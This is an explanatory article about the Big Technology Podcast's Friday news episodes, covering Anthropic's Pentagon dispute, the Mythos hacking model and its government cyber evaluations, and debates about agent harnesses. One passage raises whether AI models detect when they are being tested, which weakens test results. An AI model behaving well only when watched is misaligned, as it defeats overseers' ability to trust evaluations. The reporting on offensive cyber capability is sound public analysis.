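# The Friday news episodes of the Big Technology Podcast: Alex Kantrowitz and Ranjan Roy on AI

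## The Friday show, its two hosts and the record it leaves

The journalist Alex Kantrowitz started the Big Technology Podcast, a news and interview programme about the technology industry, in August 2020. His interviews with guests, often company executives, usually come out on Wednesdays. On Fridays, he and Ranjan Roy, co-author of the newsletter Margins, discuss the week's news for about an hour. Most of that news now concerns artificial intelligence, especially the AI labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable models.

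### How the Friday slot began

In *Introducing the Big Technology Podcast*, Kantrowitz (2020) said that people in technology had different discussions in private than in public, and that he wanted to air the private ones. A few months later, in *Big Technology Podcast*, a testimonial for the podcast platform RedCircle, he described the show's tone as honest and nuanced, with no yelling, and reported 32,000 downloads in under six months.

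There was no weekly news show at that stage. Kantrowitz's listings don't give a start date for it. The earliest episode found with Roy's name in the title is "The Fed's PR Blitz + SBF And The Media", which a Big Technology Podcast listing dates to Tuesday, 10 January 2023. For the nine weeks before that, the podcast had released one episode a week, every Wednesday. On the next two Fridays, 13 and 20 January, it released news episodes with no guest in the title. The second recapped layoffs at Google, changes at Netflix and the Davos meeting. The Friday slot probably began in those two weeks, although the titles don't show who was talking.

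By that spring Kantrowitz was calling the Friday show a weekly news recap, and other journalists sometimes joined as a third voice, including Ben Smith of Semafor, John Herrman of New York Magazine and Brian McCullough of the Techmeme Ride Home podcast. AI was then one subject among several. One edition in the Big Technology Podcast descriptions from 2023 covered a possible AI bubble and Sam Altman's testimony in Washington alongside Apple's headset, Montana's TikTok ban and the rise of the clothing retailer Shein. By contrast, Big Technology Podcast (2026) lists ten items for the edition of 6 November 2026, eight about AI and the other two about election polling and a red chair.

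### A reporter and a man in the business

Kantrowitz is a former senior technology reporter at BuzzFeed News and appears on the business channel CNBC, according to Reworked's *Alex Kantrowitz*. His book on how the largest technology companies stay on top, *Always Day One*, came out in April 2020, according to Penguin Random House's *Alex Kantrowitz*. He left BuzzFeed that year to work for himself. By late 2022, when he appeared on The Rebooting Show, a podcast about media businesses, his newsletter had nearly 100,000 subscribers.

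Kantrowitz's interviews give him unusual access to the people the hosts judge on Fridays. In 2026 his guests included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sundar Pichai of Google and, twice in April, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. What guests like these tell him often comes up again on the Friday show. He is also judging companies whose leaders he will want to interview again.

Roy has worked mostly outside journalism. He writes the newsletter Margins with the software engineer Can Duruk, and they describe it as loosely about the business of the technology industry. Weaver (2025), in *Building with words*, a profile published by Roy's employer, reports that he worked in emerging markets at Bank of America for seven years, then at the Financial Times and then at Adore Me, an online lingerie retailer. In the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, his team at Adore Me used AI to automate its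 product descriptions, which had taken whole working weeks every month. Adore Me was already a customer of Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses. Roy joined Writer in April 2025 and is its vice-president and industry lead for retail, according to The Org's *Ranjan Roy*.

Roy spoke about AI as a customer for the first two years of the Friday edition, but since then he has worked for Writer, a company that sells it. Writer's main product is a platform on which companies build and supervise agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, whereas a chatbot would only answer questions. Writer says that the agents run on its own Palmyra models, but SiliconANGLE's *Writer launches major agentic AI improvements with Palmyra X6 flagship model* (2026) reported that it made the newest one, Palmyra X6, by further training GLM 5.2 rather than training a model from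 scratch. GLM 5.2 is a freely available foundation model from the developer Z.ai, meaning a large general-purpose model on which others can build many products.

Writer also compares itself with the labs that Roy discusses. At launch, it reported that X6 averaged 0.87 over nine evaluations, against 0.86 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.80 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at a lower price than either. In the same announcement, Writer promoted upgrades to its agent "harness", the software around a model that connects it to tools and data and directs its work. Roy therefore has a professional reason to think that such software matters. This is relevant to the hosts' standing product-versus-model debate, about whether success in AI depends more on the product built around a model or on the model itself.

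Roy tells listeners that he works at Writer. In the edition of 20 March 2026 he did so twice, first about seven minutes in. But Kantrowitz introduces him as Ranjan Roy of Margins, as do the written descriptions of his 2026 episodes, which don't mention Writer.

### One edition from start to finish

The 20 March 2026 edition, *OpenAI’s Superapp Ambitions, Jensen on Jobs, Bezos’s $100 Billion Automation Fund*, runs for just over an hour. Kantrowitz opens with four headlines. After advertisements, he welcomes listeners and promises the news in "our traditional cool headed and nuanced format".

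He began the first story by reading aloud from a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's leaders planned to cut back side projects and concentrate on coding and business users. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications, had told staff that they could not let "side quests" distract them. Kantrowitz thought OpenAI was giving up on consumers. Roy agreed and thought it was a mistake, because consumers were the one market where he still saw a clear path for the company.

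The argument that followed took up much of the first half. Kantrowitz held that three years of AI companions, pendants and chatbot friends had produced no real consumer market, while businesses were paying for AI that did work for them. Roy answered that Kantrowitz was judging the market by today's products, and that a company that owned the interface people used could still take over areas such as shopping or entertainment. He added that OpenAI had a cavalier reputation on privacy and security, which would hurt it with business customers. If OpenAI took Roy's advice, a very large rival would stay out of the market served by his employer, Writer. Roy named Writer while making his case and called the business market large and attractive, so listeners could take his interest into account.

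Kantrowitz also conceded a point. The two had recorded a predictions episode at the end of 2025, and the first item Kantrowitz lists for it in *Big Technology Podcast* is "AI agents start to work". Roy had made that forecast, and Kantrowitz had doubted it. Kantrowitz now said he would "raise the white flag", since he was using such tools himself and could hardly believe it.

The hosts work from a shared preparation document but sometimes depart from it. Roy brought up a Reuters report, which he said they had not planned to discuss, that Microsoft might sue OpenAI over a $50 billion investment from Amazon. They also discussed press reports on OpenAI's plan to merge its chatbot, coding tool and browser into one desktop "super app", and on its partnerships with consulting firms. OpenAI and its rivalry with Anthropic took up nearly half the hour. Nearly every item started from another outlet's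 reporting, to which the hosts added their opinions and their own experience of the products. Kantrowitz said he had no inside knowledge of who was really running what at OpenAI.

Kantrowitz took a break after about 36 minutes to announce the following Wednesday's interview, with Senator Mark Warner, and to read advertisements himself. The second half moved faster. Both hosts liked a remark by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that companies that respond to AI with layoffs lack imagination. They joked about Meta's half-abandoned virtual world and took seriously a report that Jeff Bezos wanted to raise $100 billion to buy manufacturers and automate them.

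The last item was light, as it usually is. A publicist had pitched a reporter the term "dry chatting", which means rehearsing a painful conversation with a chatbot before having it in real life. The hosts imagined a bot so agreeable that it would welcome being dumped. Kantrowitz mentioned that he sometimes prepares for interviews by having a chatbot play the guest.

### Stand-ins, specials and a show that is easily confused with this one

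Roy appears on 17 of the 20 weekly news editions that Kantrowitz's *Big Technology Podcast* lists between 16 January and 29 May 2026. His replacements were Stephen Morris of the Financial Times at the end of January; Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, on 20 February; and Liz Hoffman of Semafor in early April. Levie's episode included a discussion of what software is once AI systems are its users. He has as much at stake in that question as Roy has in questions about agents.

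Sometimes a specialist joins both hosts. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, joined an episode about AI risks in February 2026. In October, Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, explained a serious flaw in the programming language PHP.

The edition of 14 November 2025 departed further from the pattern. Kantrowitz gave the whole Friday slot to Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, for a special report on the AI bubble. Big Technology Podcast (2025) advertises it as covering "all the bad stuff": debt, depreciation and losses. Kantrowitz meant the hour to be one-sided, so it is poor evidence of how he and Roy weigh the same questions in an ordinary week.

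In June 2026 the two hosts recorded an episode before an audience at the Big Technology AI Summit, Kantrowitz's own conference in San Francisco. Audience questions shaped much of the discussion. According to the Big Technology Podcast description, people asked how companies should plan around technology that changes so quickly, whether the United States and China can get along on AI, and what AI companies owe to society.

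M.G. Siegler, who writes the site Spyglass, appears in a separate series. He joins Kantrowitz about once a month, usually early in the month and not on a Friday, for a news discussion of similar length that covers many of the same companies. His opinions don't indicate what Roy thinks. Kantrowitz also releases emergency episodes for urgent news. On 26 October 2026, he and Dan Primack of Axios went through the filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing, and Roy gave his own view of it that Friday.

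### What descriptions and transcripts can show

Each edition has a short description, usually a numbered list of topics, and some also have a software-generated transcript. Because the descriptions cover every edition, they are the better guide to what the hosts chose to discuss and who took part, despite small faults. Some Friday editions are dated Saturday, and Levie's also appears under a second title, *OpenAI’s $100 Billion Funding Round, OpenClaw Acquired, AI’s Productivity Question*.

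They also assume listeners know a good deal of vocabulary. "Mythos" is a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first gave only to selected organisations because it was so capable at hacking. A "model card", or system card, is a lab's report on a model's tests, abilities and risks. "ARR", annualized recurring revenue, is revenue from a short period scaled up to a full year. The "circular investment problem", or circular financing, concerns deals in which a company invests in a customer that then uses the money to buy the company's chips or computing services. "RSI", recursive self-improvement, is a process in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same.

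The episode descriptions don't show the hosts' arguments. Item seven for 20 March states as fact that "Most first time AI buyers are choosing Anthropic". In the transcript, Kantrowitz is reading an Axios story based on data from Ramp, a company that handles business expenses. Anthropic received more than 73% of the spending by companies buying AI tools for the first time, up from an even split with OpenAI ten weeks earlier. Roy immediately objected that Ramp's customers, including his own employer, are a particular crowd and that most large companies don't use it, so the figures might show only what "the cool kids" were buying. Kantrowitz partly agreed, saying that Ramp's customers might adopt a kind of product early without determining which vendor wins. The summary printed above the transcript omits this exchange and credits Anthropic with 73% of new enterprise AI spending.

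The descriptions also omit whole subjects. The eleven items for that day leave out the possible Microsoft lawsuit, a Vanity Fair interview with Anthropic's chief executive that turned out to be a chatbot's imitation of him, and Kantrowitz's white flag. A topic's absence from a description is therefore weak evidence that the hosts ignored it.

Some errors in the software-generated transcripts are easy to correct, such as "Ron John" for Ranjan, "Rytr" for Writer and "sick infancy" for sycophancy. Others change the meaning. While defending the consumer market, Roy appears to say that it is premature to discount "enterprise", the reverse of his position. Either he misspoke or the software transcribed him incorrectly. Speaker labels can also be wrong. When Roy asks whether Kantrowitz would publish a chatbot's imitation and call it an interview, the transcript attributes the answer "No" to a voice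 from a car-insurance advertisement. Only Kantrowitz's next line, that he "wouldn't think about doing that", shows that the answer was his.

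## Real danger or marketing: how the hosts judge AI companies' warnings

When an AI lab warns about the dangers of a product it also wants to sell, Kantrowitz and Roy usually discuss both the danger and what the company gains by talking about it. Their most detailed arguments are about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and its launch of Mythos.

### The Pentagon dispute

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that can attack without human oversight (WBUR, 2026). The Pentagon gave the company until Friday 27 February to agree, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused the evening before.

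In *Anthropic vs. The Pentagon, Bloodbath at Block, The Citrini Selloff* (2026), Kantrowitz traced the quarrel to a minor exchange between employees. According to the Wall Street Journal, US forces had used Claude, through the data company Palantir, in the raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic employee then asked a counterpart at Palantir how Claude had been used. Talks with the Pentagon followed, and the Washington Post reported that the main issue became whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack. A defence official claimed that Amodei had answered, roughly, that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called that account false and said it had agreed to Claude's use in missile defence.

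Kantrowitz concluded that arguments about hypotheticals had escalated because Anthropic and the Pentagon had such different cultures. He had interviewed and liked both Amodei and his Pentagon counterpart, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and a former Uber executive. Kantrowitz doubted that the Pentagon had asked for either of the forbidden uses, and its spokesman denied any interest in them.

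He also thought the refusal was very good publicity. If he ran the company, he said, he might be tempted to exaggerate such a request. Amodei had published his statement during the talks, and it allowed Anthropic to present itself as the ethical AI company. Kantrowitz did not think it was only publicity, though. He credited Amodei with real values and said he probably wouldn't allow autonomous warfare either.

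Roy agreed with most of this and, to his own surprise, called a story about autonomous weapons "meh". He objected to mass surveillance, but he expected autonomous weapons to become standard unless countries agreed to ban them. Drawing on his own work, he said that companies selling agents ask customers to trust software that acts by itself, so he found it strange for Anthropic to imply that nobody can control it. Kantrowitz replied that a faulty command on a website can be fixed afterwards, whereas people die in a military operation. Roy insisted that the underlying technology was the same, then conceded the point when Kantrowitz said he would ride in a Waymo, a driverless taxi, but wouldn't give it a gun and let it arrest people.

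He was right to concede, because how reliable a system must be depends on how much harm its mistakes can do. A company can sell agents for office work and refuse to arm them without contradicting itself. Roy's objection also doesn't apply to the limit on surveillance, where the danger is that a government will misuse a system that works well. Roy did ask whether Anthropic feared malfunction or misuse, but Kantrowitz doubted that the company had any concrete worry.

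The idea that the dispute was about hypotheticals has held up less well. Stephanie Pell, a guest on Brookings' *Does the Anthropic-Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI*, pointed to a January memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required contracts to allow all lawful use. Anthropic's contract already included its two limits, so the dispute was over actual terms, however the Pentagon planned to use Claude. Within a week of the episode, the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred contractors from using its products on Pentagon projects. The US government usually reserves that label for Chinese or Russian firms, according to Chatham House's *AI wars* (2026).

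### Amodei's leaked memo

OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon. The Information's *TITV Breaking News* (2026) reported that Amodei had told his staff the deal was "safety theater". His message leaked, and Kantrowitz read long passages from it in the 6 March edition, Big Technology Podcast's *AI Revenue Explodes, Dario’s Memo, McDonald's CEO’s Baby Burger Bite* (2026). Amodei had written that the public mostly saw Anthropic as "the heroes", and had noted its app's place in the download charts. He also wrote that the administration was hostile partly because Anthropic had not donated to Donald Trump or offered him "dictator style praise". He later apologised.

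The message supports both parts of Kantrowitz's earlier interpretation. Amodei was watching public opinion closely, but he also gave a concrete reason for the limit on surveillance. The Pentagon can legally buy private data about Americans, and AI could use the data to profile their movements and loyalties. Roy at first thought governments and large companies had been doing this for years, but as he talked, he came to accept that AI makes it much easier to pick out individuals, such as critics of the government.

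Kantrowitz now thought the punishment was too serious for a marketing campaign. "If it was marketing, it backfired," he said, and then remembered that Claude had reached number one in the app stores. Roy still called it good marketing. Anthropic reported more than a million sign-ups a day, and removals of the ChatGPT app rose nearly 300% in one day after OpenAI's deal. But Claude had less than 4% of daily mobile chatbot users, against 42% for ChatGPT. These figures show that the dispute helped Anthropic with consumers, but not why Anthropic refused, because a sincere refusal would have drawn the same response.

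Kantrowitz predicted, as he had a week earlier, that the two sides would reach an agreement. They were still talking, although Amodei planned to challenge the label in court and the Pentagon had set a six-month deadline for removing Claude.

Roy thought a settlement would also have a downside. The United States was by then at war with Iran, and a missile had killed children at a school. Roy said anyone who had seen a chatbot make something up could easily imagine a similar mistake in war. Kantrowitz said it was not fully certain that the United States was responsible. He thought technology, perhaps Palantir's or Claude, had probably suggested the target, and he hoped for an investigation. He said the worst outcome for AI companies would be to learn that the military had trusted an AI system enough to let it fire.

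### The argument over Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model and Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 companies and organisations access to the model so they could find and repair flaws in their software. The hosts discussed the announcement three days later in StationLM's *Anthropic’s Mythos Dilemma, Violence Against AI, Tokenmaxxing at Meta* (2026). Neither had used the model, and Kantrowitz warned listeners that he and Roy would be speculating.

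Kantrowitz began with reasons to believe Anthropic. Mythos was said to be larger than the company's earlier models and to have needed a larger cluster of chips to train, and models have tended to improve with size. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase had also joined the Glasswing consortium. He doubted that they would all lie about the model, or join a consortium for an ordinary one.

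Roy saw no conspiracy, but pointed out that these companies have a "massive interest" in AI's success. He also cited an article in Tom's Hardware about the "thousands" of serious flaws that Anthropic said Mythos had found. Anthropic had extrapolated that figure from only 198 reports that people had checked by hand, of which they confirmed about 90%. Some of the flaws were in old software or would be hard for an attacker to use. Mythos had found possible attacks on the Linux operating system but couldn't carry them out because of the system's other defences.

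Roy then went through the timing of the announcement. Anthropic published it at 2.06 pm and released the system card at about 2.15. At 2.32 one of its researchers posted a thread of about 20 messages. Many news outlets repeated an anecdote from the thread about an unexpected email from the model. Roy said that nobody writes 20 posts in a few minutes, so Anthropic had prepared them and chosen the story it wanted the press to tell.

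Kantrowitz asked what else a company with a dangerous model should do. He thought giving it to selected organisations was a responsible middle course. Roy answered, "then don't IPO, don't raise more money". Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $380 billion, and Roy had heard that it was racing OpenAI to go public.

Roy's timeline is good evidence of planned publicity, but companies also plan the launches of products that work. His demand about money only tests whether Anthropic acts as though it believes its own warning, and a greedy company can still build a dangerous model. Roy also had a competitor's view of Anthropic, since in February he had named its Claude Cowork as a rival to Writer's product.

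Kantrowitz offered a theory that he admitted was "a little tinfoil hat". He suggested that the labs had first released ChatGPT and Claude as demonstrations, to attract customers who would pay to build on their models. Now their own apps were becoming the main business, so they had a reason to keep the best models for those apps. He quoted the investor Martin Casado, who expected everyone else to get smaller versions, or to reach the strongest models only through the labs' products. Roy liked the theory and compared it to investment advice, since anyone whose advice was good enough would use it rather than sell it. But he asked why Anthropic would then give Mythos to Google. Kantrowitz replied that the partners were getting it to test and could not resell it, and Roy accepted that.

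Kantrowitz also wondered whether he and Roy had become too suspicious. He said sceptics can become so focused on what happens if the technology fails that they forget to ask what happens if it works. Even a real advance would come with coordinated publicity and a good story. Roy acknowledged that Mythos might be such an advance, but found this hard to accept because the launch was so slick. Kantrowitz ended "somewhere in the middle", believing that Mythos had some importance but less than Anthropic suggested. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, also saw reason for cynicism in Anthropic's history, but noted that the wolf does eventually come in the fable of the boy who cried wolf.

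### What the tests and the bug reports showed

The best early evidence came from the British government's AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell AI. For *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute gave the model hacking exercises and simulated attacks. Mythos succeeded on 73% of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. One simulation required 32 steps to take over a company's network, about 20 hours' work for a person. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

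The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the AI Security Institute couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target. In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second one that no earlier model had solved, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). But Anthropic was not far ahead of its competitors. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also beaten the institute's forecast, which was already based on such abilities doubling every 4.7 months.

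The evidence from the bug reports is more mixed. Roy was right that 198 checked reports were a thin basis for a claim about thousands. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 flaws in open-source software that Mythos rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real, so the original estimate held in a sample nearly nine times as large, but they confirmed the high or critical rating for only 62.4%. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. Partners who could fix their own code moved faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

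The security expert Bruce Schneier was more critical than either host in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), published on Schneier on Security. He called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. The British tests don't directly refute his claim about Mythos, because they measured attacks on networks more than the search for unknown bugs. Mozilla's result is evidence against that claim, although it compares two different versions of Firefox.

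A later check supports his complaint about the data. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public ledger about five months after the launch. The ledger included 2,736 of 26,153 findings. Maintainers had fixed 202, and 245 were marked as withdrawn. Among the flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic's own dashboard, however, listed 421 patched flaws.

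Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that about 91% of its confirmed findings were real, because the ledger held more withdrawals than fixes. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because withdrawals make up about 9% of the ledger, close to what Anthropic's rate would produce. However, maintainers had yet to fix most of the flaws and could still reject more.

Kantrowitz's middle position has therefore held up best. Mythos was a real advance in hacking ability, and Roy was right to be suspicious mainly about how serious the flaws were. His question about what happens if the technology works also proved useful. Finding flaws became easy, but fixing them still took a long time, and Anthropic reported that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

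His theory about exclusive models held up less well, at least in this case. Engadget's *Making sense of SpaceX's messy IPO (and its messier CEO)* (2026) reported that by June Anthropic had released Claude Fable, which brought Mythos's coding power to consumers. Other companies could use it too. The Information's *‘Mr. IPO’ on SpaceX’s Historic Listing, Anthropic’s Repelling Data Retention Policy* (2026) reported that Microsoft began rolling it out, then paused over Anthropic's rule on keeping customers' data for 30 days.

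### From Steven Adler to self-improving AI

The same theme appears in episodes for which only a list of topics is available. In February 2026, before the Pentagon episode, the hosts and the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler discussed a viral essay called "Something Big Is Happening". According to the episode description, they covered what the essay got wrong about recursive self-improvement and what it got right about the pace of change. Other topics were the risks in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's decision to disband its mission alignment team, and an Anthropic researcher who had left with the warning that "the world is in peril". Marketing explains such a warning less easily than it explains one made at a product launch, because a person who resigns to issue a warning gives up pay and influence.

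They also asked whether AI models can detect when someone is testing them. If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

In June the hosts returned to the question of Anthropic's sincerity. The Big Technology Podcast description mentions a "flubbed" rollout of Fable and raises the question of whether the gaffe meant that Anthropic really believed in Mythos's power, but it doesn't identify the gaffe or give the hosts' answer. The reasoning behind the question is sound, because precautions that annoy customers are better evidence that a company believes its own claims than a warning that brings in business.

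On 6 November they asked whether Anthropic was getting close to RSI, but the podcast description again includes no answer. They also asked what AI labs would sacrifice if governments banned data centres: training, running their models, or safety.

Kantrowitz had already discussed self-improving AI with two interview guests in October. One was Sundar Pichai, whose company builds such models. The other was Kevin Roose, a journalist who had a book to promote but no AI model to sell. Roose had spent years reporting inside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to the podcast's description, he came away more worried about safety and thought the industry should slow down.

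### Violence, and an industry that can't explain its benefits

In the second half of the Mythos episode, the hosts discussed people who already saw AI as a threat. Someone had fired more than a dozen bullets at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor, and left a note reading "no data centers". Gibson and his eight-year-old son were unhurt. Kantrowitz was surprised that the shooting had received so little attention. He connected it with attacks on food delivery robots in Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Chicago, and with an arrest that Wired had reported just before the recording. The suspect had allegedly thrown a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and made threats outside the company's headquarters.

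Kantrowitz treated the violence as a symptom of wider discontent, and both hosts condemned it. The passage he read from Wired gave no motive for the attack on Altman's home, so Kantrowitz was partly drawing the link between the cases himself. Roy preferred to keep the robots separate. He said data centres are the part of AI that people can see, "a giant building being constructed in the middle of your town", and he expected more anger if energy or water became scarce.

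The hosts agreed the industry had made itself easy to dislike. Roy said its leaders tell people that half of all jobs will disappear and that AI is extremely dangerous, while AI makes a few people enormously rich. Nobody had convincingly explained how it would help everyone else. Kantrowitz noted that people who use AI are more likely to support it, but that someone can like the technology and still lose a job to it. He also thought Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisement was a mistake because it made the whole industry look worse. Roy wanted Anthropic to use the skill behind the Mythos launch to make people like AI "a little more".

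Kantrowitz expected the discontent to have political consequences. Social media companies had grown with little government interference, but AI labs need data centres, and local politicians can stop construction. Lawmakers in Maine had just backed a bill to block data centres until November 2027, and he foresaw resistance in other states. After the Democrats won the November 2026 midterms, he returned to the subject in an emergency episode with the New York Times reporter Teddy Schleifer. According to the podcast's description, they covered why voters were turning against data centres and how far a Democratic Congress could slow construction with Trump still in the White House. That Friday, he and Roy discussed whether the AI labs could help make data centres less unpopular.

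## Product or model, and how far to trust AI agents

Whatever the week's news, Kantrowitz and Roy return to two arguments, one about business and one about trust in AI agents. Roy thinks the product around a model decides which company wins, while Kantrowitz expects the companies with the best models to absorb the rest. Roy also expects people to let agents do more as they get used to them, while Kantrowitz doesn't yet want one in his inbox. Roy works at Writer, which gives him a stake in both arguments.

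### Cursor loses customers to its supplier

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI that can run models from several labs. In the 27 February 2026 episode, Roy recalled that Cursor had been synonymous with AI coding a year earlier. He had now seen a post about a company cancelling 90 Cursor subscriptions after employees said on Slack that they no longer used it. Programmers were moving to Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent.

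Roy asked whether everything would end up with the labs that make foundation models. He said that if it did, his argument that product matters more than model would be "completely wrong", and he would admit it.

Kantrowitz thought this was already happening. "The big models are just gobbling up smaller competition," he said. A general-purpose model can do the work of many specialised products, so a company that builds on one always has to worry that its supplier will become a competitor. Claude Code at first seemed to have different uses from Cursor, but then became a full rival.

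By April he was calling Cursor a "canary in the coal mine", according to StationLM's transcript, because he no longer heard about it. Roy added that Anthropic had stopped letting people run OpenClaw, an outside agent that can control a user's computer, on their ordinary Claude subscriptions and was now charging them for each use. A lab can also raise costs this way for competitors it supplies.

The Cursor story supports each host on a different point. Cursor could run Claude, so a programmer could leave it for Claude Code and keep the same model. The product changed, as Roy would expect, but the new product belonged to the company that made the model, as Kantrowitz would expect. Roy's own test was where the business ends up, and by that test the story counts against him. The evidence was weak, though, because it was one post about one customer, and Roy said they didn't know what was happening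 to Cursor's revenue. Proving Kantrowitz wrong would require independent products to keep their customers while switching freely between models.

### How much a harness is worth

In April Roy cited a Stanford study to support his side. He said that changing the harness around a fixed model could produce a sixfold performance gap on the same benchmark. He suggested that perhaps Mythos wouldn't matter at all and it was "all about who's got the best harness". Kantrowitz understood the idea but vowed never to endorse the word "harness". Roy also said that harnesses were what had excited him about his work at Writer since the previous July.

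*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) does open with the sixfold figure, but the figure comes from another team's paper, *SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested coding agents on 50 tasks based on the iPhone app of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. The model Claude Opus 4.5 completed six tasks (12%) in Cursor and one (2%) in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. Two more successes in OpenCode would have cut the gap to twofold. The tests also checked only the text of the proposed changes, without running the app.

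Another result from Tian and colleagues supports Roy more strongly. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also completed 12% of the tasks when it ran Z.ai's GLM 4.6, at less than half the cost of Cursor with Opus. A good harness can therefore make up for a cheaper model. But Cursor was losing customers even though it had the better harness in the sixfold benchmark comparison.

Lee and colleagues measured smaller gains in their own tests. In their system, a coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, writes a harness. The system tests it and saves the code, the score and a full record of the test, which the agent reads before writing another. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses. The best one for sorting texts into categories was right 48.6% of the time, 7.7 points better than a leading harness designed by people. Another, which looked up similar solved problems, raised the average score of five models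 on 200 olympiad-level mathematics problems by 4.7 points.

Their paper also compares two Anthropic models on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long computing tasks. Opus 4.6 passed between 58.0% and 81.8% of the tasks depending on the harness, although Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the top score from the code that harness's developers had published. The weaker Haiku 4.5 passed between 13.9% and 37.6%. Changing the harness moved each model's score by up to 24 points, but Haiku in its best harness still finished 20 points behind Opus in its worst. The model therefore matters more than the harness when one model is much stronger, but if two companies have models of similar strength, a 24-point difference could easily decide which one has the better agent.

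Other comparisons disagree about the usual size of the effect. Donahue (2026), in *The Harness Moves the Score*, found a median gap of about 16 points in 64 cases, across nine benchmarks, where the same model ran in two harnesses. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports gaps of no more than 8 points for two models in three open-source harnesses, most of them too small to distinguish from chance. But some harnesses used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. Labs charge for these units of text, so the choice of harness can determine whether an agent is affordable even if it barely changes what the agent can do.

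Roy was right that harnesses matter, but the sixfold figure is an extreme case. It is also unclear how long a company can keep such an advantage. The most successful change that Lee and colleagues' system made for TerminalBench-2 was to give the model a list of the available files, programming languages and tools before it started, which saved it two to four steps of looking around. This took about 80 lines of code, which a competitor could copy.

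A model also wrote that code. If models become good at building harnesses, the company with the best model may also get the best harness, which would support Kantrowitz's view. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) measures this ability and reports clear differences in 7 of 10 pairs of models. Still, a company without its own model can pay to use the best one for this job, as the Stanford team did.

### Renting a model or owning one

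In late March, in Big Technology Podcast's *Why OpenAI Killed Sora, Did Apple Just Save Siri?, Meta’s Big Loss* (2026), Roy said that companies besides OpenAI and Anthropic were building agents for office work, including Sierra and Notion. Kantrowitz replied that many such companies used the labs' models, so the labs would probably benefit whoever won.

In response, Roy predicted that more companies would customise or fully train their own models instead of paying a lab for access. He pointed to Writer's Palmyra models, to the software company Intercom, which had just announced its own model, and to Cursor, which he said had quietly used another developer's. Kantrowitz was sceptical, but promised to "eat crow again" if he was wrong.

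Roy works at Writer, which has since taken this approach by building Palmyra X6 on a freely available model. That shows it can be done, but an example from Roy's own employer is weak evidence that many other companies will do the same. The forecast also partly supports Kantrowitz's view, because owning a model matters if product companies need their own to avoid depending on the labs. The product can decide everything only if good models are cheap and easy to replace.

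By July 2026 that looked more likely. The description of one Big Technology Podcast episode that month begins with record-breaking results from Kimi K3, a Chinese model, followed by the question of whether the price of the best AI was about to drop. The next item is "It's all about the product now". It isn't clear from the description which host thought so, or whether the other agreed. Around the same time, the hosts asked whether AI products were becoming commodities too. If they are, a good product won't give a company a more lasting advantage than a good model does.

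The topics in the Big Technology Podcast's description for 9 October also tend to support Roy's view. Meta and Microsoft were cutting back their plans for Claude, and the hosts asked whether standard models such as Meta's Muse Spark were good enough. Elon Musk, who has his own model, Grok, had said that his agent, Grok Bot, would use all models, including Anthropic's. The description jokingly counts him as a member of the "Harness Hive", the show's name for listeners who share Roy's enthusiasm.

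Two weeks later, after Kantrowitz had interviewed Sundar Pichai, the hosts asked whether Google's chief executive was "team product or team model". Google makes both, so Pichai's choice is partly about how to allocate computing power. The same episode covered which Google teams have priority and how Pichai divides computing power between cloud customers and AI research. In the interview, he and Kantrowitz had discussed why Google was giving up short-term cloud revenue to support research. That decision puts models ahead of cloud sales, but it doesn't show whether Google would choose a better model over a better assistant.

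Not everything had ended up with the labs by then, so Roy had no reason to concede. But the labs had become product companies themselves, with apps such as Claude Code and OpenAI's super app. If one of the labs wins, both hosts can say they were right.

### Who presses send

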